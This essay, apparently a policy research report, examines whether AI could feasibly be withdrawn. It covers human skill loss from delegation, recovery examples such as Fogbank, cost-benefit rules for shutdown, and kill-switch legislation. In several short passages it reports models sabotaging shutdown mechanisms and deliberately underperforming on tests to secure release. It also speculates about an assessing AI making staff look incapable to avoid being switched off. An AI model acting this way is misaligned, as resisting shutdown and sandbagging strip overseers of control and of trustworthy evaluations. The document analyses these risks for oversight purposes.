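The learning rate from the school scores also can't be the rate at which people learn from scratch, because at α = 0.013 a year, children who knew no mathematics would need about 400 years to reach the average level for 15-year-olds. The fitted rate probably measures how slowly national averages change, which depends on much more than how fast a person can learn.

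Permanent loss is still possible in the model if people start delegating again. Suppose people have lost all their skill, and a government bans an AI with K = 0.90. After 92 units, their skill has recovered to 0.5 and the government lifts the ban. The AI is still much better than they are, so even a little delegation will grow, and their skill may collapse again. To prevent delegation from growing at first, the ban would have to last until they matched the AI, which takes about 135 units.

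The paper claims that removing AI does not restore capability that has fallen too far, but under the paper's equations, capability always recovers if AI is removed for long enough. The model therefore gives more reason to doubt short bans than to doubt that AI can be withdrawn.

### School scores and benchmarks

The school scores come from PISA, an international set of tests for 15-year-olds run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The paper fits its first equation to 102 mathematics results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption to represent delegation. The equation has three fitted numbers and accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

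This is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the variation is between countries whose scores already differed in 2003. Three numbers can't produce 15 different starting scores, so the paper presumably starts each country's curve at its observed score. It compares models using the Bayesian information criterion, which is lower for models that fit closely and higher for those with more parameters, so lower is better. Its model gets 521, against 541 for separate straight lines and 547 for exponential curves. But the exponential model's value includes a penalty for having a different starting level for each country. Penalising the paper's model for its 15 starting scores too would add about 69 and put it last, although fitting those scores instead of using the observed ones would offset some of the increase.

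Internet adoption is also a poor measure of how much schoolwork pupils delegate. NDTV's *501 In 2006 To 469 In 2025* reports that in the latest PISA round, pupils who used digital devices for up to an hour a day averaged 507 in science, compared with 499 for those who reported no use and 434 for those who used them for five to seven hours. Pupils in all three groups could live in countries with the same internet adoption. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* provides a more direct measure, reporting that 46% of pupils in OECD countries use AI chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

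The 2025 scores, which were not used to fit the model, provide another test of it. At the fitted rates, the average mathematics score could have fallen by at most about 6 points after 2022, even if pupils had delegated everything. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports a fall of 9 points in mathematics and 14 in reading, with no change in science. Chatbots may have accelerated the decline, which would support the idea behind the model but not its fitted rates. If pupils were losing their general ability to think for themselves, however, it would be harder to explain why science scores did not fall too.

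Some of the evidence fits the model, which predicts that scores fall more steeply where more people are online. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that mathematics scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries between 2015 and 2025, but only 8 points elsewhere. But these groups of countries also differ in wealth, schooling and how well pupils scored to begin with. None of the countries withdrew the internet, so the scores can't show how pupils would recover without it.

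The measure of AI capability has a different weakness. *The enrichment paradox* divides a model's score by human experts' score on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, then caps each ratio at 1 and averages them. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57, GPT-4 gets 0.86 and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, gets 0.96. A disputed law exam result is enough to lower GPT-4 to 0.83, which is below the threshold.

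Because of the cap, even a much better model can score at most 0.04 higher than GPT-4.1. Once models match experts on all four tests, K is 1, and at that value the equations make full dependence the only stable outcome in every profession. But a perfect score on a medical exam doesn't mean that AI can do everything a doctor does. The paper tries to allow for this with a setting for scope, the fraction of tasks AI can do, and uses it to explain why calculators have been harmless, but neither equation includes that setting.

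### Forgetting and relearning

Psychologists have measured forgetting far more thoroughly than recovery. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People's performance had barely fallen immediately after training, but it had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores followed a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of the group had done just after training.

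Arthur and colleagues also found that people lose cognitive skills more readily than physical ones, and accuracy more readily than speed. This could make AI harder to withdraw, because it mostly does cognitive work. But many participants in such studies have only just learned the task. A claims officer with twenty years' experience would probably forget less in a year than one who had just finished training.

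Long periods without practice matter most for AI, but *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) notes that earlier reviews used relatively few studies, most of which covered short periods. It assembled 1,344 results from 457 reports to examine how skill loss grows with time. However, it covers skills that involve movement, so it is more relevant to a surgeon than to a benefits clerk.

A person who fails a test after a long break may still relearn the skill much faster than a beginner would learn it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured this in the nineteenth century by comparing how long he took to learn lists of syllables with how long he took to relearn them. *The enrichment paradox* cites his research when it uses ε = 0.25 for individuals instead of 0.01. With ε = 0.25, recovery from 0 to 0.8 takes 2.4/α, less than half the time it takes with 0.01. The Norwegian colonoscopy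 results are also mildly encouraging, but those doctors had used AI for less than two years.

The airline groundings of 2020 and 2021 could provide better evidence. Many pilots stopped flying for months and then returned, and airlines routinely test pilots in simulators. Airline records could show how many sessions pilots needed to get back to standard after three, six or twelve months away. But returning pilots had aircraft manuals, instructors who knew the job and colleagues who had kept flying. Even a fast recovery wouldn't show that an industry could recover after losing all three.

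### The warhead material Fogbank

The US nuclear weapons programme came closer to that situation with Fogbank, a secret material used in the W76 submarine missile warhead. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for the US Congress, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had to make the material again after dismantling most of its production facilities in the 1990s. The NNSA had kept few records from the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to produce Fogbank had retired or left.

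NNSA knew in 2000 that having to make Fogbank again was one of the biggest risks in its plan to refurbish the warheads. It planned to build a new plant, practise in a small surviving pilot plant and consider a substitute material. But it gave up on the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could again. It stopped work at the pilot plant in 2003 for lack of money, resumed the following year, and opened the new plant about a year late. That left half the planned time for relearning the process.

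In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year late. According to GAO, NNSA spent $69 million more than it had planned: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant on standby, partly to maintain the technicians' skills.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, but the new material was purer than the old. The warhead needed one of the missing impurities, so they had to change the process to put it back. The original workers may never have known that the impurity mattered, in which case even a careful record of what they knew would have left it out.

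NNSA denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blames the ordinary difficulty of restarting complex production, though it concedes that losing experienced staff made this harder. The Center itself argues that the audit shows terrible management, not a shortage of expertise. Better management would probably have shortened the delay by giving staff more time to discover the impurity problem, but they would still have had to discover it.

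Fogbank is fairly reassuring evidence that lost ability can return. Production had stopped for roughly a decade, and restoring it took about eight years. But NNSA had advantages that a hospital or benefits office might lack. It had a pilot plant, national laboratories and a customer willing to pay. The old warheads also remained in service while it worked, whereas a hospital's patients could not wait eight years.

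Good records help people recover lost skills. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still uses detailed records of every process at Rocky Flats, a closed plant that made thousands of plutonium cores for warheads. A bank that stops using its rules engine could similarly keep the code, the tests and the reasons for each rule at almost no cost. Records are less useful for skills that are hard to put into words, such as noticing a flat growth in the bowel during a colonoscopy.

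### When nobody is left to teach

Suppose a benefits office needs 160 people who can decide claims by hand. If it still employs 160 former caseworkers and each needs a six-week refresher course, it could have them all ready in six weeks. If its staff have only ever worked with AI, it has to train them from scratch, and how long that takes depends on how many teachers it can find.

Suppose training takes a year, each teacher can take four trainees, and those who qualify can teach the following year. With five teachers, the office would have 25 qualified people after one year, 125 after two and 625 after three, so it would pass 160 in the third year. With one teacher, it would have 125 after three years and 625 after four, so it would need only one more year. But with no teachers, training couldn't begin until someone had worked out the job from old files and by trial and error, as NNSA did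 with Fogbank.

Having one teacher rather than none can thus matter more than having five rather than one. The recovery formula behaves similarly. Getting from 0 to 0.8 takes 5.9/α when ε is 0.01 and 8.3/α when ε is 0.001, but if ε is zero, people who have lost all their skill never recover. An office could therefore protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping a few people who do the work by hand and can teach it. They would have to be good at it, since everyone trained later would inherit their mistakes.

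Average capability, H, doesn't show how skill is spread across staff. An office where half the staff are fully competent and half know nothing has an H of 0.5, as does one where everyone is half competent. In the first office, the competent staff can start teaching the others right away, but the second may have nobody who can handle a difficult claim. *The enrichment paradox* reports that its equations predict 46% to 152% more capability loss than its simulation, because some simulated people delegate little and stay skilled.

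The simulation also assumes, pessimistically, that newcomers can't learn more than their colleagues know on average. In each step, 2% of people leave, and their replacements arrive with the average skill of those who remain. When every newcomer instead started with a capability of 0.5, skill declined more slowly but still collapsed. Neither version includes teachers, so the simulation can't show what would happen if an institution deliberately kept a few.

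### Slower recovery as a warning

Ecologists have found that some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden collapse. A lake that used to clear within a week of a storm might start to take a month. Its condition may also fluctuate more. The paper suggests watching for both signs in people's skills as AI improves, but doesn't test whether they would appear in time.

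Its equations give a reason to monitor delegation as well. Near full human capability, people recover from a small loss of skill at a rate of α(1 + ε), however good the AI is, but a small burst of extra delegation fades at a rate of γ(1 − K), which approaches zero as K approaches 1. With γ = 0.5, the burst takes 10 time units to shrink to about a third of its size when K is 0.80, 20 units when K is 0.90 and 100 units when K is 0.98. People's skill stays slightly reduced for as long as the extra delegation lasts.

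An office that logs its AI use could measure how long staff take to return to their old habits after a busy month in which they relied on AI more than usual. If they used to return within a week and now take two months, they may be close to depending on AI permanently. The log would be more informative than a skills test given to a handful of staff, because their scores would vary too much by chance.

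The warning could still come too late. In the simulation, random variation makes people dependent well before K reaches 1, so a few unlucky months could start the collapse while recovery from small disturbances still looked fairly quick.

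## Whether a high cost makes switching off infeasible

Suppose a country's hospitals would lose $50 million a day at first if AI were switched off, and the daily loss would shrink steadily to zero over two years. The total loss would be about $18 billion, and most of the indicators would be at warning levels. Sceptics point out that the government could still order the AI off and accept the loss. Whether it should do so depends on what the AI might do if left running, which none of the indicators measures.

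### Dependence without loss of control

The sceptics most often compare AI to electricity. Hardly any country could get through a year without electricity, because water pumps, hospitals and payments would fail. If the harm from an outage were the test, switching off electricity would have become infeasible generations ago. Yet people still decide which power stations to build or close, what electricity costs, and who gets it first in a shortage. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegating to AI doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

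People control electricity partly because they can close one power station while the others keep running. Sceptics expect that governments could likewise stop a dangerous AI system without removing all the others. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes to which flight-control software had contributed. As Perez recounts, China acted on 11 March, Europe on 12 March and the United States on 13 March, before investigators had established a cause. The US ban lasted 20 months. Airlines lost the use of that aircraft type but kept flying others.

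Replacing a faulty AI system with another works as long as the fault is confined to one system. It is hard to imagine a discovery that would make a government want to remove all electricity, but easier to imagine one that casts doubt on most AI models at once. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials on 13 models. Models from several companies sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task, and some did so in up to 97% of runs. The situations were artificial, and the results don't show that such behaviour is common in ordinary use. But if all the leading models shared a serious fault, replacing one with another would not remove the danger. The electricity comparison is therefore a good argument against worrying about dependence itself, but a weaker argument against keeping some ability to manage without AI.

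### Losses that governments have accepted

Governments have sometimes accepted losses that would have seemed unthinkable beforehand. Before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, nuclear power supplied more than a quarter of Japan's electricity. Afterwards, reactors that stopped for routine inspections stayed off, and from September 2013 to August 2015 none ran. Power companies burned imported gas, coal and oil instead, at an extra cost of trillions of yen a year. Households and firms also used less electricity.

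In spring 2020 many governments closed schools, shops and workplaces to slow the spread of Covid-19. The British economy shrank by about a fifth in three months, although part of that loss would have happened anyway because people were staying at home to avoid infection. In 2019 a planner would probably have said that a government couldn't feasibly close most of the country's shops. Sceptics can fairly say that in normal times people tend to underestimate what a society will bear in a crisis.

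But Japan lost only one source of electricity and had other power stations to turn to, so its experience is closer to a provider exit than to a full withdrawal. The lockdowns left hospitals, food shops, power and water open or running, and these are the services where losing AI could do the most harm. Both cases are good evidence that societies will accept a large loss of income, but they don't show that societies would accept losing essential services.

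People could also see the dangers, because television showed explosions at the Fukushima plant and governments published daily Covid deaths. Many governments spread the cost by borrowing to replace lost wages, and most people expected the closures to end. Stopping an AI would certainly cause harm too, but people may dispute the case for doing it. When the US government moved against Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, it disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that other public models had comparable capabilities and that nobody had shown any harm.

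An order to halt an industry's work can end up in court even after a visible disaster. The US Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew out in 2010. According to Perez, a judge blocked the order because the department had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. An AI company could make the same argument if a government tried to stop all large models because one had caused a disaster.

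The drilling losses fell heavily on one region and one industry. Perez cites an estimate of roughly 60,000 lost jobs on the Gulf Coast, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. People who stand to lose that much have a strong reason to fight an order. Their opposition slowed and complicated the stop but did not make it impossible. The department withdrew the first order and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court found that this did not breach the judge's ruling.

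### Weighing the danger against the loss

A simple rule makes the disagreement more precise. Let p be the probability that leaving an AI on leads to a disaster that switching it off would prevent. Let H be the harm of that disaster and L the loss from withdrawal. A government that wants to minimise expected harm should switch the AI off when

p × H > L, or equivalently p > L/H.

Suppose the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm. If withdrawal costs $1 billion, the government should act once the probability of disaster exceeds 0.1%. If the country becomes more dependent and withdrawal costs $10 billion, the probability has to exceed 1%, even though the danger is the same.

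The evidence also has to be about ten times as strong. Suppose officials initially put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000, then see a worrying test result. If that result is 100 times as likely when a disaster is coming as when it isn't, it multiplies the odds of disaster by 100. The table shows how strong the result has to be for each cost of withdrawal.

| Loss from withdrawal | Probability of disaster needed | How many times likelier the test result must be if a disaster is coming |
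|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.1% | About 100 |
| $10 billion | 1% | About 1,000 |
| $100 billion | 10% | About 11,000 |
| $1 trillion | 100% | No result is strong enough |

As the last row shows, withdrawal becomes infeasible in a definite sense once it costs as much as the disaster, because no evidence can then justify it. In practice the limit is lower. If even the best tests could never raise the estimated probability of disaster above 5%, no government following the rule would pay more than $50 billion to withdraw the AI. Withdrawal could therefore become infeasible even if its cost stayed the same, if models became better at hiding what they can do. Perez describes experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests where a good score would have prevented their release.

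Sceptics can answer that some disasters would be bad enough to justify withdrawing a system at almost any cost. If the harm were $1,000 trillion, a $10 billion withdrawal would be worth ordering at any probability above 1 in 100,000. But nobody can reliably distinguish a probability of 1 in 50,000, which would justify the withdrawal, from one of 1 in 500,000, which would not. This reasoning would also let anyone justify almost any shutdown by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster.

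The loss also depends on what the government orders. If replacing one faulty model with a competitor's would cost $200 million, a 0.02% chance that the danger is real is enough to justify it, compared with 1% for a full withdrawal costing $10 billion. This is the sceptics' most practical argument. A short pause may be worth ordering even on weak evidence if it lets engineers find out whether the danger is real.

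Switching off an AI can also cost lives. Suppose an AI sorts emergency patients, and withdrawing it for a month would cause 200 deaths through delays. If a hidden fault could kill 20,000 people, the rule favours withdrawal once the probability of that exceeds 1%. Comparing deaths with deaths avoids putting a price on a life, but it doesn't make the decision much easier. The families of the 200 would know which minister to blame for withdrawing the AI, while nobody could identify the people saved, so a minister might well require a probability far above 1%.

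How a system is switched off also affects how many people die. In July 2013, firefighters put out a fire on the locomotive of an oil train parked above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and, following railway instructions, left the locomotive shut down. With no locomotive running, nothing supplied air to the train's brakes. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. A hospital that switched off its AI all at once could similarly discover too late that something else relied on it. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, doesn't define that term.

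### What US bills would require

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a full shutdown, covering a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez identifies the bill as the first such proposal to recognise that stopping an AI has downsides.

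A duty like this could prompt developers to find out which hospitals and power companies rely on their models. It could also give them an excuse not to shut a model down, and the excuse would get stronger as they signed up more essential services as customers. A law would work better if somebody other than the developer estimated the disruption.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would cover AI systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing. It would apply to companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. According to a draft dated 13 July, these companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security.

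The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order the company to act. The incidents that would allow this include:

- an AI interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- an AI hiding its capabilities or actions from a monitoring system;
- unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- an AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

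A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day.

Under the draft bill, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing rules about what companies must be able to do. But it doesn't expressly require the Secretary to weigh the effects of a shutdown when issuing an emergency order. It says only that the order should be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident, although the company would have to tell users, where practicable, how the order might affect them.

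Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. According to the same article, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because that incident began during a test of an unreleased model and the draft excludes structured testing.

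Some critics think that using the switch would cause the kind of widespread harm it is meant to prevent. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that it could disrupt businesses overnight, and that it could harm the economy if officials used it too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects small companies to suffer most, because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Both companies sell security products, but the concern is reasonable.

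A high cost is mainly a reason not to order a shutdown carelessly. A model could disappear just as suddenly if its developer went bankrupt, so a business without a fallback already runs that risk. An off switch adds some risk, because somebody might use it by mistake or impersonate the person entitled to use it. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

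Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute suggests in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies might meet only the government's minimum requirements, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Such requirements could easily overlook dependence on AI. A developer could satisfy regulators by proving that its model shuts down on command, even if none of the hospitals using it could cope without it. Barlet also expects a switch to increase the use of AI in the long run, because organisations would trust it more. If he is right, the law would make it technically easier to switch AI off but also more disruptive to do so.

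Perez's own proposals would limit the damage from a bad order. Officials would have to specify what must stop, limit the disruption to other users and set conditions for restarting. An order would expire after a short period unless officials again showed it was necessary. Regular renewal makes sense under the decision rule because both the danger and the losses from a shutdown can change. Engineers may learn within a week that the danger was smaller than it looked, while a hospital's losses may grow as its staff become exhausted. The AI Kill Switch Act sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for restarting.

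### Whether Perez's incident study could detect dependence

If dependence already made AI hard to switch off, one might expect to find harmful systems that people left running because they needed them. Perez's study, which found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 AI incidents, seems a good place to look for them. The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. Perez used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex separately to answer fixed questions about each incident, then settled some of their disagreements personally and the rest by rules chosen in advance.

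The models first recorded what had stopped the system, if anything. Something stopped it in 241 incidents, most often a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its own product. A technical cut-off inside the system accounted for only 32 of these. The models then classified whether a stop would have been possible. The results for the 972 incidents without a stop are as follows.

| Could somebody have stopped the system? | Incidents |
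|---|---|
| Yes, but nobody did | 340 |
| Only with legal authority that nobody had | 506 |
| Only with technology that nobody had built | 126 |
| No, not even in principle | 0 |

The zero in the last row is evidence neither for nor against the sceptics' view, because Perez's study could not have detected dependence. Perez counts a stop as available if somebody could have pressed a switch or used a legal power, whatever the consequences. A hospital that kept a faulty model running because its patients would die without it would go in the first row, alongside a company that didn't care. None of the codes Perez describes records what a stop would have cost, whether the service had a fallback, or why people did not use an available switch.

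Some of the 506 legal gaps may also hide dependence. Perez's main example is COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It stayed in use for years despite documented errors and racial bias because, according to Perez, no institution had been set up to review or withdraw it. Some courts may also have come to rely on its scores, although judges had sentenced people without them before and could presumably have done so again.

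The 340 unused stops are more promising to examine, but the count is rough. The two models' answers on whether a stop was possible matched in only about 60% of all incidents. In 273 of the 972 unstopped cases, their answers differed on whether a stop was available but unused or possible but absent. Where no other rule settled the question, Perez counted the stop as available.

The database is also poorly suited to finding dependence. Many entries concern deepfakes and other harmful content, which Perez's rules automatically classified as legal gaps when it spread through online platforms. A hospital doesn't rely on deepfakes, so stopping them wouldn't disrupt its work. And an operator that tolerates a faulty system because it has no alternative may never report an incident.

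Researchers could return to the 340 cases and also ask the operators what would have stopped working if they had switched the system off, and how long they would have needed to replace it. An operator worried about blame might exaggerate its dependence on the system, so researchers would have to check the answers against staffing records or a drill. Even 20 well-documented cases in which dependence was the reason for leaving the system on would be better evidence than the database now provides.

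## Whether the measures would warn in time

A study of services that kept a faulty AI running because they needed it would help other services, but it would come too late for the ones it described. An indicator can help a service avoid that position only if it changes early enough to leave time to complete the remedy.

Suppose a benefits office needs 100 clerks who can decide claims by hand to maintain a minimum service without AI. It has 160, and 12 leave each year. Training a new clerk takes two years. If the office cancels its training course, it will be down to 100 clerks after five years, so it has to restart training within three. An alarm set at 110 clerks would go off after about four years and two months, only ten months before the office reached its limit.

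To leave two years for training, the office would have to set the alarm at 124 clerks, the minimum of 100 plus the 24 who will leave while recruits are in training. If the office reported its numbers once a year and the regulator took another six months to act, the alarm might have to be as high as 142. The cancellation itself gives the full five years' warning, and reversing it at once would take only about 12 training places a year.

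### Leading and lagging measures

Economists distinguish leading indicators, which change before the economy does, from lagging ones, which change afterwards. Building permits are a leading indicator because builders usually need them before they start work. The measures of AI withdrawal can be ordered in a similar way.

| When it changes | Measure | Value as a warning |
|---|---|---|
| On the day of a decision | Closing a manual process, deleting old software, cancelling a training course | Can lead by years |
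| Within months | AI share, number of newcomers who do the work by hand | Leads, with some false alarms |
| Over years | Cover ratio, unaided performance, supplier concentration | Leads only if the alarm leaves time for the remedy |
| During a drill | Share of normal service sustained | Confirms a loss before an emergency does |
| After an outage | Actual cost | Confirms a loss that has already done harm |

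Advance estimates of an outage's cost depend on whether the backups work, so they are more useful for choosing which services to monitor than for detecting that a service is losing its fallback. The index of supplier concentration can also lag, because it rises after firms have signed their contracts and the UK survey that measures it has recently appeared only every two years.

The measures that warn earliest produce the most false alarms. The Financial Stability Board suggests using job advertisements to track demand for AI skills, and a regulator could likewise count advertisements for trainee posts. But an office may stop hiring trainees because it expects fewer claims, not because it expects AI to do the work. A false alarm would do little harm if the regulator began by asking the office why it had stopped hiring.

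A more serious objection is that dependence may grow without anyone making a decision. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, quotes one anonymous expert who wrote that overreliance "evolves silently" and becomes extremely hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it. This describes fading skill well, because no doctor decides to get worse at spotting growths. Warning of that has to come from tests without AI, or from signs such as staff taking longer to return to their old habits after a busy month. But somebody has to approve deleting a bank's old rules or ending a training course. Indicators are therefore more likely to warn early that an institution is dismantling its fallback than that its staff are forgetting how to use it.

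### Britain's analogue telephone network

Britain's move away from analogue landlines shows how precisely a country can date and count the removal of an old technology. The UK government's *Telecommunications Modernisation* timeline sets 31 January 2027 as the deadline for every user of the analogue network run by Openreach, a BT company, to move to a newer service. In some places the copper wires will stay in use after that, carrying digital signals until fibre arrives. The timeline also lists the first 108 telephone exchanges due to close, most of them with deadlines between April 2028 and December 2030.

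The number of lines still to move is public too. According to ISPreview's *Openreach Warn 1.5 million UK Analogue Phone Lines Yet to Make Digital* (2026), 1.5 million remained on 31 July 2026, down from 1.9 million in June. ISPreview put the April figure at about 2.5 million. Over a million remained in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Rural Residents Fear Landline Switchover Could Cut Off Emergency Calls*, so fewer than about 170,000 lines a month had moved since July. At that pace the last million would take about six months, and the deadline was less than three months away, so anyone could see from the public count that the programme was running late.

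The count doesn't show what depends on each line. Ofcom, the regulator, was asked how many businesses the closure would affect, and replied that it held only the numbers of lines and channels (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). It also didn't know which areas the closure would affect most. ITPro's *Openreach issues last-ditch warning over legacy business lines* reports that about 44,000 services that carry several calls at once were still active in November, many of them in hospitals, emergency services and schools. Openreach's director of customer migrations worried about old lines in plant rooms and cupboards where "nobody realizes what still depends on it".

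Early warning helped organisations that used the time to find their own analogue phone lines. The fire and rescue service began six years before the deadline and identified more than 5,000, including those its control rooms use for 999 calls. It expects to move them all in time. For household lines that miss the deadline, Openreach will offer a temporary emergency voice service at a wholesale price of at least £35 a month (Jackson (2026), in *Openreach confirm post-January 2027 measures for UK analogue phone switch-off*). The service won't work with the multi-call services that many hospitals still use.

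Phone companies acted to protect the people most at risk only after harm had occurred. BT announced the closure of its old phone network in November 2017. Six years later, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *New measures to better protect vulnerable customers agreed with Telecoms firms* described serious incidents in which personal alarms used by elderly and disabled people had failed after their lines moved. After these incidents, phone companies agreed not to force customers onto the new network until they were confident they could protect them. BT later postponed the closure from December 2025 to January 2027, a delay that Silicon UK's *BT Extends Deadline For PSTN Switch To Digital Landlines* links to these alarm users. In November 2026 MPs were still asking what would happen in a long power cut, since the old network carried its own power and the new phones need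 mains electricity or a battery.

A public date is a good leading indicator that an old technology is being retired, but it doesn't ensure that anyone prepares. When AI replaces an older system, the loss of that system could be harder to notice. People who use analogue phones every day complain when they stop working, but a bank that has moved all its payment checks to AI may have nobody who uses the old rules daily and would notice if they were deleted.

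The old technology may also become unreliable before its official closing date. Suppliers have stopped making spare parts for the analogue network, so engineers repair it with parts from sections that have already closed, according to the UK government's *Moving landlines to digital technologies*. Reported incidents rose by 45% in 2024. A bank could similarly keep its old rules on a server for years without updating them, and never report them as retired. A useful record would include the date the old method last handled real work successfully.

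### Combining the measures

An official responsible for hundreds of services may want a single score for each. The table gives four scores for each of three invented services. Each score is the fraction of a requirement that the service meets. The supplier score is the share of AI work that other suppliers could take over in time. The equipment score covers the forms, computers and old software needed for manual work. The switching score is the share of teams that could switch to manual work within the time allowed.

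| Service | Suppliers | Equipment | Switching | Trained staff | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.1 |

The average ranks A above B, although A has only a tenth of the staff it needs for manual work. In a full withdrawal, most of its well-equipped desks would be empty. Averaging treats a surplus of one thing as making up for a shortage of another, which is reasonable for two suppliers of similar models but not for desks and clerks. The amount of manual work is limited by whatever is scarcest:

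manual service = min(equipment, switching, trained staff).

Suppliers are missing from this formula because none of them could provide AI during a full withdrawal. In a provider exit, the service can choose between another supplier and manual work, so it can do at least as well as the better of the two:

service after a provider exit = max(suppliers, manual service).

Service A scores 0.9 for a provider exit and 0.1 for a full withdrawal. A single score would hide this difference, so the official should keep both.

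Taking the minimum has its own faults. A and C both have a minimum of 0.1, so A could lose most of its suppliers and equipment without any change in its score. The minimum is also sensitive to measurement error. If a service is sound on all four measures but each has an independent 10% chance of a falsely low reading, the chance of at least one falsely low reading, and so a false alarm, is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

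A separate trigger for each measure would produce just as many false alarms, but the official would know which measure to recheck. Each trigger could also allow for the time its remedy takes. A shortage of forms might need attention a week before it matters, and a shortage of clerks two years before. Separate triggers are probably best for deciding what to do about a particular service, while the minimum is a reasonable way to choose which services to inspect first.

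### What a trigger could require

Sienicki and Sienicki expect independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested procedures to make interrupting an AI less disruptive. Triggers could require organisations to maintain all three.

| Trigger | Required response |
|---|---|
| An organisation plans to close a manual process or delete old software | A drill using only what would remain after the closure |
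| Trained staff fall below the minimum plus expected departures during training | Restart training immediately |
| A drill fails to sustain the minimum service | Move no more work to AI until a later drill succeeds |
| No other supplier could take over within the impact tolerance | Test a plan for leaving the present supplier |

An organisation can comply with the limit on further delegation at once, whereas restoring its staff may take years. It gives up only the savings it would have made by moving more work to AI. But the limit doesn't repair the fallback, and staff may keep losing skill at the present level of AI use, so the limit needs a deadline for passing the next drill.

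Telephone companies already work under one such trigger. Under the UK government's *Public Switched Telephone Network charter*, they may not move someone with a personal alarm to a digital line until the company, the customer or the alarm provider has confirmed that a working replacement is in place. A bank could similarly have to show that it has another way to check payments without the model before it deletes its old rules.

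*The enrichment paradox* proposes a much earlier trigger, based on how capable AI has become in a particular field. Once AI passed a certain level, institutions would have to take steps to preserve human skill, which could prompt action before any skill was lost. But by the paper's own measure, AI has already passed the estimated threshold, so the trigger would apply almost everywhere and a regulator couldn't use it to decide which hospital to inspect.

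Regulators should choose triggers in advance, because restoring staff will look expensive once a service is running without them. The response may still be wrong in some cases, so someone outside the organisation should be able to grant a temporary exception. Shelby argues that a senior manager who can't describe the fallback for a critical AI system has failed in a duty, not just missed a technical detail. Naming that manager in the rule would make it harder for everyone to assume someone else was responding.

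### Who does the measuring

Operators have reasons to bias the figures in both directions. A hospital may exaggerate how well it could manage without AI when its regulator asks for evidence of readiness, then exaggerate its dependence when a minister considers ordering the AI to be switched off. Vendors also gain from exaggerated dependence.

A regulator could use these opposing incentives by publishing each organisation's readiness figures and using the same figures to decide whether a shutdown would be tolerable. A hospital that claimed in March that it could treat 80% of its patients without AI would have to explain in September why it could now treat only 20%. The hospital could still be wrong, but it would have less to gain from giving whichever answer suited it at the time.

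The AI under assessment may also prepare the figures used to assess it. Suppose an office tests its clerks on 200 claims and has its usual AI mark their answers. If the AI gets 3% of claims wrong, a clerk who decides all 200 correctly could appear to have made six mistakes. If the clerk and the AI make the same mistake, nobody notices. These errors can occur without any intent by the AI, although a model that tried to avoid being switched off would have a reason to make people look incapable. The Financial Stability Board encourages authorities to explore AI tools for monitoring AI risks. Such tools could save a lot of work, but in tests like this one, people should recheck a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answers.

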